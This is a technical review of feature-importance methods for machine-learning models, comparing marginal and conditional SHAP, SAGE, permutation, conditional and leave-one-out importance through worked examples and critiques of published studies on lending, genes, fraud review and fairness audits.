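SHAP's theory defines its values with a conditional average, but its software approximates that with a marginal average. On the causal view, the marginal average is the correct one. If that view is right, researchers who worked on estimating the conditional average more accurately were making SHAP worse.

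### Testing the premises

The claim that the inputs cause the output is hard to deny, since $f$ is software. Janzing and colleagues distinguish an applicant's actual age from the number in the age column, and only the number has to cause the output. The argument therefore does not require assumptions about how age affects work experience. But not everyone who asks for an explanation is asking about these causes. For example, a regulator who wants to know whether predictions differ by ethnicity will learn little from the fact that ethnicity is not an input.

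The weakest step in the argument is treating dropping an input as intervening on the others. Dropping an input can also mean not knowing its value. A loan officer who has lost the page with an applicant's work history, but can see that the applicant is 22, will assume a few years of work at most. Setting the known inputs and letting the rest vary freely is a sensible way to study software, but causal theory does not show that a missing feature must be interpreted this way.

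Someone who accepts this step still has to choose a population. The argument rules out conditioning on the known features, but it doesn't determine whether the replacements should come from all applicants or only from those the bank approved.

Overwriting one cell of a data table does not alter the next, so an intervention on a model's inputs leaves the dropped inputs alone. An intervention on a person often does change them, because someone who spends longer in education usually starts work later. The effect on other inputs also depends on which calculations count as part of the model. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a dataset with a feature $X_3 = X_1X_2$. If the product has its own column, marginal removal will give the model cases in which the product is wrong. If the software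 multiplies $X_1$ and $X_2$ itself, the product is always right. Both systems treat every customer identically, but their marginal scores can differ.

### Does conditional removal confuse correlation with causation?

In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) extends the causal argument to criticize conditional removal. Rozenfeld starts with a version of the Shapley value that adds causes before their effects. With two features, causation can run in only two directions, and the conditional score is the average of the scores for both.

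The ice-cream model, $f(x) = x_1$, makes this concrete. Suppose the station and the shop both have a reading of 1, and the correlation is 0.8:

| Assumption | Score of the station | Score of the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The station's reading affects the shop's | 1 | 0 |
| The shop's reading affects the station's | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average, equal to conditional SHAP | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Neither thermometer affects the other, and both respond to the weather. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional removal produces false causal links from correlations, and calls it "fundamentally flawed".

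The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Every Shapley value for two features is an average over two orders, and we don't have to read each order as a causal direction. The 0.8 in the table is the station's average reading on days when the shop's reading is 1. Anyone can check that against the records without believing that one thermometer affects the other. Rozenfeld also says the result holds for any number of features, but he demonstrates it only for two.

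He treats extrapolation, the main complaint against marginal removal, as a practical problem that analysts can often reduce. That is too optimistic when features always move together, because analysts can't learn the right predictions for the missing combinations by collecting more of the same data.

### The case from information

Frye and colleagues start from the fact that a model can have many formulas. Suppose the other features in a dataset determine a person's sex exactly, through some function $g$. A developer can then replace a model $f$ that uses sex, $x_1$, with one that doesn't:

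$$\tilde{f}(x_2, \ldots, x_d) = f\big(g(x_2, \ldots, x_d),\, x_2, \ldots, x_d\big)$$

Both models make the same prediction for every real person, and their conditional scores are the same. But the marginal score for sex, which may be large in the original model, is zero in the rewritten one. In the paper's terms, conditional scores reflect a feature's information content, while marginal scores reflect the model's algebraic dependence on it.

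A dishonest developer can exploit this. The census experiment described earlier came close to such a rewriting, since the marginal score for sex was zero although the model's predictions had barely changed. Kumar and colleagues describe a related attack by Slack and other researchers, in which a model discriminates against real applicants but gives unbiased predictions on the artificial cases that KernelSHAP creates. A low marginal score is therefore poor evidence that a model is fair, especially when the developer knows how the auditor will test it.

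The argument is less convincing as a general case for conditional removal. Real features rarely determine sex exactly, so deleting the column usually changes some decisions. The difference between $f$ and $\tilde{f}$ also matters to an engineer who wants to know whether a typing error in that column could do harm.

Frye and colleagues also show what conditional scores become when a model is as good as possible. If a classifier's output equals the true probability of each class, $p(y \mid x)$, then averaging out the missing features conditionally gives

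$$f_S^c(x_S) = p(y \mid x_S)$$

This is the best possible prediction from the known features alone, so the scores describe how informative the features are about the outcome.

They checked this with survey data on drug use. A random forest predicted whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken each of ten other drugs. The researchers then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracy. These agreed with the conditional scores of the single original forest. The data made the task easy, because with ten yes-or-no features one can estimate the conditional averages by counting. Still, the result helps anyone studying the data, because they can explain one good model instead of training a thousand, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how a particular forest works.

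### The case from probability

Covert and colleagues argue that a model restricted to some of its features should obey the ordinary rules of probability. A classifier estimates the probability of an outcome given all the features. When some features are missing, it should estimate the probability of that outcome given only the remaining features, and the two estimates should be compatible.

Marginal removal can break this requirement. Suppose a lender's applicants are either young with little work experience or older with a lot, in equal numbers. The model also has outputs for the combinations that never occur:

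| Applicant | Share of applicants | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| Young, little experience | 50% | 30% |
| Young, much experience | 0% | 50% |
| Older, little experience | 0% | 70% |
| Older, much experience | 50% | 10% |

With no features known, the average prediction is 20%. If only age is known, marginal removal gives 40%, halfway between 30% and 50%, for both a young applicant and an older one. Learning the applicant's age would therefore double the estimated risk whatever the age was. This is inconsistent, because an estimate that is certain to rise to 40% should already be 40%. Conditional removal gives 30% for the young applicant and 10% for the older one, which average to the original 20%.

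Covert and colleagues prove, both for classifiers and for models that predict an average, that for any given distribution of the features, conditional removal is the only method that avoids such contradictions. A few other methods are also consistent, but with a made-up distribution in which all the features are independent. Quantitative input influence (QII), for example, draws every missing feature separately. In the lending example it would give 40% before and after learning the age, which is consistent but wrong about the average applicant.

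The proof is sound, but it applies only if the restricted output is a belief about the outcome. On the causal view, this output is the model's average response when someone sets certain inputs, and such responses don't have to obey the rules for updating beliefs. The 40% figure correctly describes what the lender's model would do if someone paired ages and work histories at random. Both sides have valid arguments, but they start from different views of what is being averaged.

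### Kumar's dilemma

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22" because either kind of removal loses something that users want. They focus on indirect influence. A feature has indirect influence if changing it alone changes no prediction but it carries information about features the model uses.

Adler and other researchers want a score to detect indirect influence, because a lender can discriminate by postcode without recording ethnicity. Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the output. Conditional removal suits Adler's aim and marginal removal suits Merrick and Taly's, but as earlier sections described, conditional removal is difficult to estimate and marginal removal creates unrealistic cases.

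Kumar and colleagues show that extra columns can change the conditional score of even a feature that has no copy. In the earlier example of the house with a prediction of 310 thousand euros, floor area scored 70 and district 40. Suppose the restricted predictions in that example are conditional, and a new column duplicates the district under another name. Floor area then comes first in a third of the orders, where it adds 60, and after at least one district column in the rest, where it adds 80. Its score rises to 73.3, and the two district columns get 18.3 each, or 36.7 together.

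If the analyst knows that one column determines the other, they can use asymmetric Shapley values to consider only the orders in which the cause comes first. The duplicate then scores zero. But the scores now depend on how much the analyst knows about causes, which Kumar and colleagues see as a serious limitation.

No single list of scores can both reveal indirect discrimination and ignore unused columns, because a protected attribute that enters through a proxy is itself a column the model doesn't use. That is a good reason to report two scores, but a weaker reason to abandon Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey say that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. This goes a little too far, because one of the two is often plainly wrong once someone has said what the explanation is for.

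### Loans and genes

Chen and colleagues take the practical view that the choice depends on the use, and support it with two experiments.

The first concerns loan applicants. The researchers trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a company that arranged loans between individuals, to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted log odds of default (the scale on which a logistic regression is linear) much more than following the conditional ranking.

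This outcome was almost inevitable. In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly how far the log odds fall when that feature moves to its mean. An applicant who starts with the largest positive value and works down therefore lowers the log odds at least as fast as with any other ranking, including the conditional one, whatever the data. Suppose the model uses the number of recent credit applications, with a coefficient of 1, but doesn't use the number of open accounts, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. For someone one standard deviation above average in applications and two above in accounts, the conditional values are 0.2 for applications and 0.8 for accounts. An applicant following the conditional ranking would close accounts first, which wouldn't change the log odds.

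The experiment thus illustrates, more than it tests, the correct point that advice on changing a model's output has to concern inputs the model uses. Even marginal scores are limited as advice. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one standard normal feature, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$. Someone with $x = 1$ has a large SHAP value of 2, which might suggest raising $x$ further, but any change to $x$ would lower the model's output.

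In the other experiment, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated each patient's response to a drug. The response was the summed activity of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise, so the researchers knew which genes mattered. They fitted a lasso regression and ranked the genes by mean absolute SHAP value, once using marginal SHAP and once using conditional SHAP. Down to each position in the list, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes than the marginal one.

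Here the choice of model helped conditional removal. When several genes are correlated, a lasso tends to keep one and set the others to zero. If it drops a gene that matters, marginal removal gives that gene a score of zero, and only conditional removal can give it credit. Unlike the loan result, this advantage was not guaranteed, because conditional removal also gives credit to irrelevant genes that correlate with important ones. But the simulation was also favourable in that the true relation was linear and the data included every gene that mattered.

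Chen and colleagues then replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that is more popular for this kind of work and tends to share weight among correlated features. Using marginal scores, they found more of the true genes with the elastic net than with the lasso, and did about as well as with conditional scores for the lasso. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds. In this case, at least, conditional removal largely made up for a poor choice of model.

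### Fraud analysts and a fairness audit

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of score in realistic settings, using 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. For each case, participants saw a model's risk score, either alone or with a chart of SHAP values. They decided whether the case was risky and said how confident they were. The charts had the same design but used eight different versions of SHAP, including marginal and conditional ones.

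No version reliably made the decisions more accurate. Conditional charts raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% compared with no chart, while marginal charts raised them by 11%, which could be due to chance. The charts showed fast approximations of the SHAP values. On average, the conditional approximation identified the correct top feature only 63% of the time, compared with 80% for the marginal one. The added confidence is therefore a drawback of conditional charts, at least in this fast form.

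*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) includes a comparison in fairness auditing. The audit looks for models that produce similar results for two groups in different ways, for instance by favouring one group on education and the other on age. A second model, the "inspector", predicts each person's group from the SHAP values of the first model's prediction for them. If the inspector does better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently.

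The comparison covered four prediction tasks based on American census data and one pair of ethnic groups. The measure was the AUC, the probability that the inspector ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task | AUC with marginal scores | AUC with conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.736438 | 0.736439 |
| Employment | 0.747923 | 0.747923 |
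| Moving house | 0.690734 | 0.690735 |
| Travel time to work | 0.790512 | 0.790512 |

The nearly equal results were to be expected because both the predictor and the inspector were linear. For a linear predictor, marginal scores are weighted sums of the feature values, and so are conditional scores if the calculation assumes normal features. A linear inspector can usually undo either set of weights and recover the same information. The results therefore don't show that the choice is unimportant in fairness audits.

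The inspector's own coefficients for the income task were also almost identical, apart from one reversed sign that looks like a misprint. This suggests the two sets of SHAP values hardly differed. A more informative comparison would use a non-linear model and features for which the two kinds of score differ.

### Weighting predictions by how realistic they are

Some researchers have looked for a middle way. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, keep the spliced cases of marginal removal but give unrealistic ones little weight. They fill in missing features from a fixed baseline case $x'$ and multiply the model's output by the probability density $p$ of the resulting case:

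$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{-S})\; p(x_S, x'_{-S})$$

An impossible combination of feature values has a density of zero, so the model's output there cannot affect the scores. The method also needs only the density of complete cases, which is easier to estimate than a conditional distribution for every subset of features.

The drawback is that the scores' total, $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$, no longer depends on the prediction alone. A model that gave every applicant the same 10% risk would still produce non-zero scores for applicants who are more typical than the baseline, because a feature can get credit for making an applicant more typical.

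Yeh and colleagues tested how easily a developer could hide a bias. They trained a model to predict income from census data and deliberately biased it by sex. They then changed its behaviour on unrealistic cases while keeping its predictions the same for over 99% of the test cases. The marginal score for sex fell sharply. Conditional scores also fell by more than half, while the density-weighted score barely changed.

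The result for conditional scores does not contradict the stability theorem in the section on marginal removal, because that theorem concerns exact scores averaged over real cases, and Yeh and colleagues had to estimate their scores. In one version of the experiment they altered the estimator itself, and in another the estimated density gave some weight to unrealistic cases. The experiment therefore mostly shows that an attacker can exploit a poor estimate, which is still a concern because auditors have only estimates to work with.

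They also removed the highest-scoring pixels from 50 photographs and measured how fast an image classifier's output fell. Density weighting did best when they measured output times density, the quantity it is built on, but the ordinary baseline method did better when they measured output alone.

### Shuffling within groups

Subgroup permutation is a simpler compromise. The analyst groups cases with similar values of the other features, then shuffles the feature of interest only within each group. For example, the analyst might swap work experience between applicants in their twenties, but never between a 22-year-old and a 60-year-old.

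The size of the groups determines how close the result is to PFI or CFI. For the earlier model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, with a correlation of 0.9 between the features, the score of $X_1$ is:

| Where $X_1$ is shuffled | Score |
|---|---|
| Among all cases (PFI) | 2.00 |
| Within the upper and lower halves of $X_2$ | 0.97 |
| Within each quarter of $X_2$ | 0.61 |
| Among cases with the same $X_2$ (CFI) | 0.38 |

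Swapping values only within groups removes the most absurd combinations, even with just two groups, and the analyst can see exactly which applicants swapped values. The score for each group can also be informative, for example by showing how much experience matters among young applicants. But the scores depend heavily on the grouping, so they mean little unless the analyst reports the groups. Some unrealistic combinations also remain within each group.

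### Tracing information to the model's inputs

In *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)*, König, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021) work out how the two kinds of score connect rather than trying to merge them. Like Janzing and colleagues, they distinguish a variable in the world from the corresponding input to the model. In their example, a model uses postcode and job experience, and ethnicity is associated with postcode. Conditional SAGE can show that ethnicity matters but not which input it acts through.

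Their method measures how much of a variable's importance reaches the model through a particular input. The analyst scrambles all the inputs, then restores only the chosen one, and only as far as the variable predicts it, and records how much the loss falls.

Suppose two ethnic groups are the same size, and the model predicts the outcome exactly by adding a postcode rating to an experience rating, each with variance 1. The postcode rating averages 0.6 in one group and −0.6 in the other, while experience is unrelated to both postcode and ethnicity. If we use squared loss and average predictions before computing the loss, as SAGE does, knowing a person's ethnicity reduces the loss by 0.36. Restoring only the postcode gives the full 0.36 and restoring only experience gives nothing, so the lender can tell that the postcode rating is the input to change.

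The calculation also works in reverse, from an input back to its sources. Postcode on its own reduces the loss by 1, and ethnicity can account for 0.36 of that.

For an audit of hidden proxies, this is the most useful of the three compromises, because it identifies both the source of the information and the input that carries it. It requires samples from the conditional distributions but no causal graph, and it can't show that ethnicity causes anything. König and colleagues note that the analyst can reuse the same samples for every pathway. This saves computation, but an error in the samples can then affect all the pathways.

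## What an importance score shows about the world

Many people compute importance scores mainly to learn about the world, not the model. A doctor who trains a model to predict a disease from blood measurements, for example, mostly wants to learn about the disease. Importance scores can help with this, but drawing conclusions about the world from a model requires extra assumptions that depend on the score.

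### Standalone and added information

Ewald and colleagues separate two things the doctor might want to know about a measurement $X_j$. It has standalone information if it helps to predict the disease $Y$ by itself ($X_j \not\perp Y$, where $\perp$ means independence). It has added information if it still helps once all the other measurements $X_{-j}$ are known ($X_j \not\perp Y \mid X_{-j}$).

A blood test that is informative on its own could work as a cheap screening test. If the doctor already has all the other results, the test is worth taking only if it adds information to them. The doctor can also ask whether a test adds information to a particular subset of the others, for instance to find out whether three cheap tests can replace an expensive one.

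A feature can have either kind of information without the other. Suppose again that we have two fair coins, and the outcome is 1 when exactly one shows heads. Seeing one coin leaves the chance of a 1 at one half, so neither coin has standalone information. But once one coin is known, the other determines the outcome. Now suppose the outcome equals $X_1$, and $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus a little noise. $X_2$ predicts the outcome well by itself but adds no information once $X_1$ is known.

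So no single score can be zero exactly when a feature carries no information about the outcome on its own and also exactly when it adds none to the other features. To check for standalone information, the doctor may not need a model. Ewald and colleagues point out that it is simpler to test directly for dependence between the feature and the outcome, for example with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion.

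### What zero and non-zero scores imply

Ewald and colleagues worked out what can be concluded from each importance score. In the table, "optimal" means that no model could have a lower average loss of that type.

| Score | Non-zero implies | Provided that | Zero implies | Provided that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFI | Standalone information | The feature is independent of the others once the outcome is known | No standalone information | The model is optimal for cross-entropy, and the feature is independent of the others, both overall and once the outcome is known |
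| CFI | Added information | The replacement values are right | No added information | The model is also optimal for cross-entropy |
| Conditional SAGE, $v(\{j\})$ | Standalone information | The model is optimal for squared error or cross-entropy | No standalone information | The model is optimal for cross-entropy |
| Conditional SAGE value | The feature adds information to at least one set of others, possibly the empty set | The model is optimal for squared error or cross-entropy | The feature adds information to no set | The model is optimal for cross-entropy |
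| LOCO | Added information | Both the full and the retrained model are optimal for squared error or cross-entropy | No added information | Both models are optimal for cross-entropy |

The coin example shows why PFI needs this condition. In a perfect model of the coins, each coin has a high PFI, although neither alone gives any information about the outcome. The coins are independent until the outcome is known, after which either one determines the other. Dependence between the features themselves can also make PFI misleading, as with the model $x_1 - x_2$, where a feature unrelated to the outcome had a PFI of 2.

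CFI depends least on the quality of the model. As in the ice-cream example, redrawing a feature that adds no information leaves the average loss unchanged, even for a bad model, so a non-zero CFI means that the feature adds information. The difficult part is estimating the replacement values.

A feature's LOCO depends on how well the retrained model can recover that feature's information from the others. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives an example where it can't. Let $X_1$ be uniform between −1 and 1, and let $X_2$ and the outcome both equal $X_1^2$. Knowing $X_2$ adds no information once $X_1$ is known. But a linear regression without $X_2$ can't compute the square from $X_1$ and can do no better than predict a constant, so its squared error rises from 0 to about 0.09. A flexible model could compute the square, so $X_2$ would have a LOCO of zero.

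The conditions for drawing a conclusion from a zero score are the hardest to meet, because nobody can be sure that a model is optimal and estimated scores are rarely exactly zero. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a feature is uninformative than a high CFI or LOCO score is that the feature is informative.

### Features that affect only the spread

Every rule for a zero score in the table requires cross-entropy. Squared error doesn't suffice because it rewards only a correct average.

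Suppose a commute takes 30 minutes on average in any weather, and its times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 minutes on dry days and 10 minutes on wet ones. The best model for squared error predicts 30 minutes every day and ignores the weather, so the weather scores zero under PFI, CFI, SAGE and LOCO. Yet someone who allows 40 minutes will be late on about 16% of wet days and almost never on dry ones.

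Raskutti and colleagues state the general rule that, with squared error, equal losses with and without a feature imply only that the feature doesn't change the outcome's average, given the other features. For yes-or-no outcomes, equal losses also imply that the feature doesn't change the outcome's distribution, given the other features, because the average is the probability of a yes, which determines the whole distribution.

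*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* deals with the gap by assuming that the noise in the outcome is independent of the features, which excludes cases like the commute. It argues that a predictive model can't support any stronger notion of importance. That is true of models that predict only averages, but analysts can also train models to predict quantiles or whole distributions, and the weather would matter for those predictions.

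### Conditional SAGE as an average of information

For a classifier that is optimal for cross-entropy, conditional SAGE has an exact meaning in terms of information. Entropy, $H(Y)$, measures how uncertain the outcome is. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. As described earlier, conditional removal turns an optimal classifier into the true probabilities $p(y \mid x_S)$. Their average cross-entropy is $H(Y \mid X_S)$, the uncertainty that remains when the features in $S$ are known. The value function is therefore

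$$v(S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_S) = I(Y; X_S)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that the features provide about the outcome. Adding feature $i$ to the set increases the value by

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = H(Y \mid X_S) - H(Y \mid X_S, X_i) = I(Y; X_i \mid X_S)$$

which is the conditional mutual information. The Shapley formula averages these increases, so, as Covert and colleagues show,

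$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \omega_S\, I(Y; X_i \mid X_S)$$

None of the terms can be negative, so nothing cancels, and the value is zero only if the feature adds nothing to any set. A positive value doesn't reveal which set the feature adds to. For the noisy copy in this table, the original is a fair yes-or-no variable that equals the outcome, and the copy is wrong 10% of the time:

| Feature | Bits alone | Bits added to the other feature | Conditional SAGE |
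|---|---|---|---|
| Either coin | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Original | 1 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Noisy copy | 0.53 | 0 | 0.27 |

A coin and a noisy copy are opposites, but both get a positive score. To tell which kind of information a feature has, a reader needs the two middle columns rather than their average. The same reasoning applies to squared error with an optimal model, with explained variance in place of bits.

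Real classifiers aren't optimal, but one forest in the drug-use experiment by Frye and colleagues, described earlier, came close enough that its conditional scores matched those from 1,024 retrained forests. Both sets of scores used the true answers and divided up the model's accuracy, so they belong with the loss-based scores.

The comparison also included TreeSHAP, whose scores did not match. They roughly followed the marginal scores, but were higher for the most predictive drug and somewhat lower for the rest. Frye and colleagues explain that trees tend to split on the most predictive features first, and TreeSHAP gives higher scores to features that a tree splits on early.

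### Five features with known answers

Ewald and colleagues tested the rules on simulated data. $X_1$, $X_3$ and $X_5$ were independent standard normal features. $X_2$ was a nearly exact copy of $X_1$, with noise of standard deviation 0.001, and $X_4$ was a copy of $X_3$ with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The outcome was

$$Y = X_4 + X_5 + X_4X_5 + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ also had a standard deviation of 0.1. For squared error and the ideal model, the exact scores are easy to calculate:

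| Feature | Error saved by the feature alone | Rise in error without it (LOCO) | PFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_3$ | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_4$ | 1.01 | 0.02 | 4.04 |
| $X_5$ | 1.00 | 2.01 | 4.02 |

The paper says that only $X_5$ has added information, but strictly $X_4$ has some too, because $X_3$ doesn't determine it completely. The LOCO of $X_4$ is 1% of $X_5$'s, so it would be nearly invisible on a chart. But removing $X_4$ would triple the ideal model's error, from 0.01 to 0.03.

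The researchers trained a random forest and a linear model that included products of pairs of features on 7,000 cases. Both explained over 99% of the outcome's variance in the 3,000 test cases. Conditional SAGE and LOCI (leave one covariate in), which trains a model on one feature alone and compares it with a constant prediction, both correctly picked out $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$ as informative. CFI and LOCO picked out $X_5$.

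PFI assigned positive importance to $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the linear model, although neither is related to the outcome. The fitted model contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which is close to zero on real cases, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal, but not after shuffling. By itself, this term gives $X_1$ a PFI of $2 \times 0.36^2 \approx 0.26$, about 25 times the model's test error of 0.0103. Marginal SAGE had the same problem and gave both features negative scores.

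The PFI of 0.36 is itself due to chance. The two columns are so nearly identical that 7,000 cases barely determine how the model should weight the difference between them. The standard error of that weight is about 1.2, so another sample could easily have produced a weight of 1 or −1, and therefore a PFI of 2.

### Why PFI and LOCO disagree about bike rentals

The bike-rental example from the beginning can now be settled. The data cover 731 days with 12 features, and a random forest explained 90% of the variance in test data. PFI and LOCO both put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 among the top six features, but in different orders. (A later passage of the paper lists six features for LOCO without humidity or the day count, so the exact LOCO ranking is unclear.)

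PFI shuffles the temperatures, so the forest has to predict July rentals from January temperatures, and its error jumps. LOCO deletes the temperature and trains a new forest, which can use the season and the month instead. A feature with a high PFI and a low LOCO therefore usually shares its information with other features, though the PFI may also come from predictions on impossible days. A LOCO clearly above zero suggests that the feature adds information the others lack. Which feature matters most for bike rentals depends on which of these meanings the data scientist chooses.

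Ewald and colleagues go further and warn that the features with the highest PFI may not be associated with rentals at all. MCML's *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), a summary from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, where several of the researchers work, repeats the warning for doctors choosing biomarkers. The warning is logically correct, but for temperature and bike rentals, a simple plot would show that the two are associated.

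*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* disputes the warning. In its boosted trees trained on the bike data, the year had a PFI score of zero but positive conditional SAGE and LOCI scores. The paper regards the year as unimportant and concludes, contrary to Ewald and colleagues, that PFI detects added information.

In the version of the data that Ewald and colleagues used, the number of days since the start of 2011 determines the year exactly, so the year adds no information to the day count. The year can still be informative by itself, which is what LOCI measures, so the positive scores were not mistakes. The paper's theory assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others, which isn't true here. The zero PFI also depended on luck, because a model that used the year in place of the day count for some of its splits would have given the year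 a positive PFI.

Most of the dispute comes from different definitions of PFI. Ewald and colleagues define it for whatever model the analyst has. The other paper defines it for the ideal model, which ignores every feature that adds nothing. Given its assumptions, that paper proves that a feature's PFI in the ideal model is non-zero exactly when the feature adds information. This matches the five-feature table, where only $X_4$ and $X_5$ have a non-zero PFI. But the linear model in that simulation, which explained 99.7% of the variance, was still not close enough to the ideal model for its PFI to be right.

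Even an ideal PFI is a poor guide to how much a feature adds. For example, $X_4$ has a slightly higher PFI than $X_5$ but adds a hundredth as much.

### Defining importance by its zero

The same paper proposes a "minimal axiom" for all importance measures: a score should be zero exactly when the feature adds no information beyond the other features. PFI, CFI, LOCO and marginal SAGE satisfy it for the ideal model, but conditional SAGE does not. The names are confusing because marginal SAGE, not conditional SAGE, identifies which features are informative conditional on the rest. It can do this because marginal removal gives credit only to features that the model uses, and the ideal model uses only features that are informative in this sense.

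This axiom suits analysts who want the smallest set of features that predicts well. It is more than a minimal requirement for a doctor looking for a cheap screening test, who would be badly served if a good predictor scored zero because a better one exists. The paper concedes that importance is subjective, but still requires an important feature to add information beyond what the other features provide.

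Its suggestion about how to compare methods is more useful. It groups them by the quantity they would converge to with unlimited data, whatever the procedure. LOCO and half of CFI, as mentioned earlier, share a target for squared error and an ideal model $m$. It is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(m(X) \mid X_{-j})\right]$$

known in sensitivity analysis as the total Sobol' index. (The paper's own definition has $Y$ in place of $m(X)$, which wrongly includes the noise in the outcome.) On the bike data, methods with this target gave similar scores and rankings even though some retrained the model and others redrew the feature. If CFI and LOCO disagree strongly, then, at least one of them is a bad estimate, whereas a disagreement between PFI and LOCO may be perfectly genuine.

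Raskutti and colleagues ask researchers to say what a score of zero is supposed to mean, without choosing one definition themselves. It might mean that the prediction function never responds to the feature, that the feature has no information on its own or adds none to the other features, that a given type of model predicts equally well without it, or that changing it has no effect on the outcome.

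They apply this to models that predict how a cell responds when researchers suppress one of its genes. Suppressing any gene disturbs the cell, so a model can outperform a baseline based on untouched cells by learning this general disturbance, without learning anything about particular genes. The claim that it makes no difference whether a gene was suppressed is separate from the claim that it makes no difference which gene was suppressed, and a test of the first is easily mistaken for a test of the second.

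### Uncertainty from retraining

Burk and colleagues distinguish three targets for an importance analysis. The first is a single fitted model. The second is the learning algorithm, meaning the models it would typically produce from samples of a given size. The third is the true relationship between the features and the outcome, which analysts approximate with the strongest model they can build.

A confidence interval that is valid for one target can be far too narrow for another. Scoring the five-feature linear model on a million test cases would have made the interval around its PFI of 0.26 for $X_1$ tiny, but the score would still have been due to chance in the training sample. An analyst has to retrain the model on other samples to detect this.

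Repeated samples from one dataset overlap, so the refitted models resemble one another more than models fitted to fresh data would. A standard correction, proposed by Nadeau and Bengio in 2003, accounts for this by multiplying the variance of the scores by $1/K + n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$ instead of the usual $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of refits. With 25 refits and 90% of the data used for training, the interval becomes almost twice as wide. The xplainfi package offers this correction and warns users who run fewer than 10 refits.

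Another check, PIMP, compares a feature's PFI with the scores that arise by chance. The analyst shuffles the outcomes, retrains the model, computes PFI, and repeats this many times. Shuffling breaks the link between features and outcomes but preserves the relations among the features, so the resulting scores show how high PFI can get when no feature is informative.

Testing many features also produces false discoveries. Among 20 useless features, a test at the 5% level will flag one on average. Burk and colleagues recommend limiting the expected share of discoveries that are false in exploratory work, and the chance of even one false discovery when confirming a result.

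LOCO is especially sensitive to retraining because it measures the difference between the errors of two trained models, each with its own chance flaws. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, LOCO varied more than methods that keep the model fixed. A version that evaluates the two models on separate data, which makes its statistical tests valid, varied so much that one of the paper's charts leaves it out.

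### Models that predict equally well

Many models may predict about equally well on the same dataset while using different features. Researchers call these models a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) measures how much this can matter. It ranks features by how much worse the trees become without each feature, first using only the best small decision tree and then the 10,000 best. Kendall's tau compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

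| Dataset | Best tree against 10,000 trees | 100 trees against 10,000 trees |
|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| anneal | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| bank | −0.22 | 0.64 |

On the bank data, the ranking from the single best tree predicted the ranking from the larger set slightly worse than a random ranking did. Using just a hundred trees gave a much more stable ranking.

Analysts can report the range of a feature's scores across the Rashomon set. If the range stays well above zero, every good model of the type studied relies on the feature. The range does not cover other types of model or account for unmeasured variables. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) extends the approach to unmeasured variables.

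### Averaging models or averaging scores

An analyst with ten trained models can compute importance scores for each model and average them, or average the models' predictions and compute importance scores for the combined model. Earlier work mostly averaged the scores. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* argues for combining the models first.

For LOCO, the main part of the error is the difference between two excess losses, that of the model without the feature and that of the full model. Averaging ten LOCO scores averages these excess losses but doesn't reduce them. Averaging the predictions does, because some of the models' chance errors cancel before the loss squares them. The paper derives that combining $B$ models whose outputs have a correlation of $\rho$ multiplies the error in LOCO by roughly

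$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}$$

compared with averaging the scores. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would cut the error to 55%. This holds only if the error comes from instability. If the model type can't represent the true pattern, averaging won't help.

In simulations with 20 features, combining the models before computing the scores brought LOCO and SAGE closer to the truth and separated relevant from irrelevant features better, for both forests and neural networks. CFI scores hardly changed because CFI uses the same model before and after redrawing the feature, so most of the model's excess loss cancels in the subtraction.

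The researchers then predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They kept the 50 of 2,922 proteins with the strongest individual linear associations and trained ten boosted-tree models. The combined model explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for the average single model. Both ways of computing LOCO ranked leptin and FABP4 highly, which have well-known links to body fat. Combining the models also gave clear scores to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, which are related to insulin, but their error bars largely overlapped zero when the researchers averaged the separate scores.

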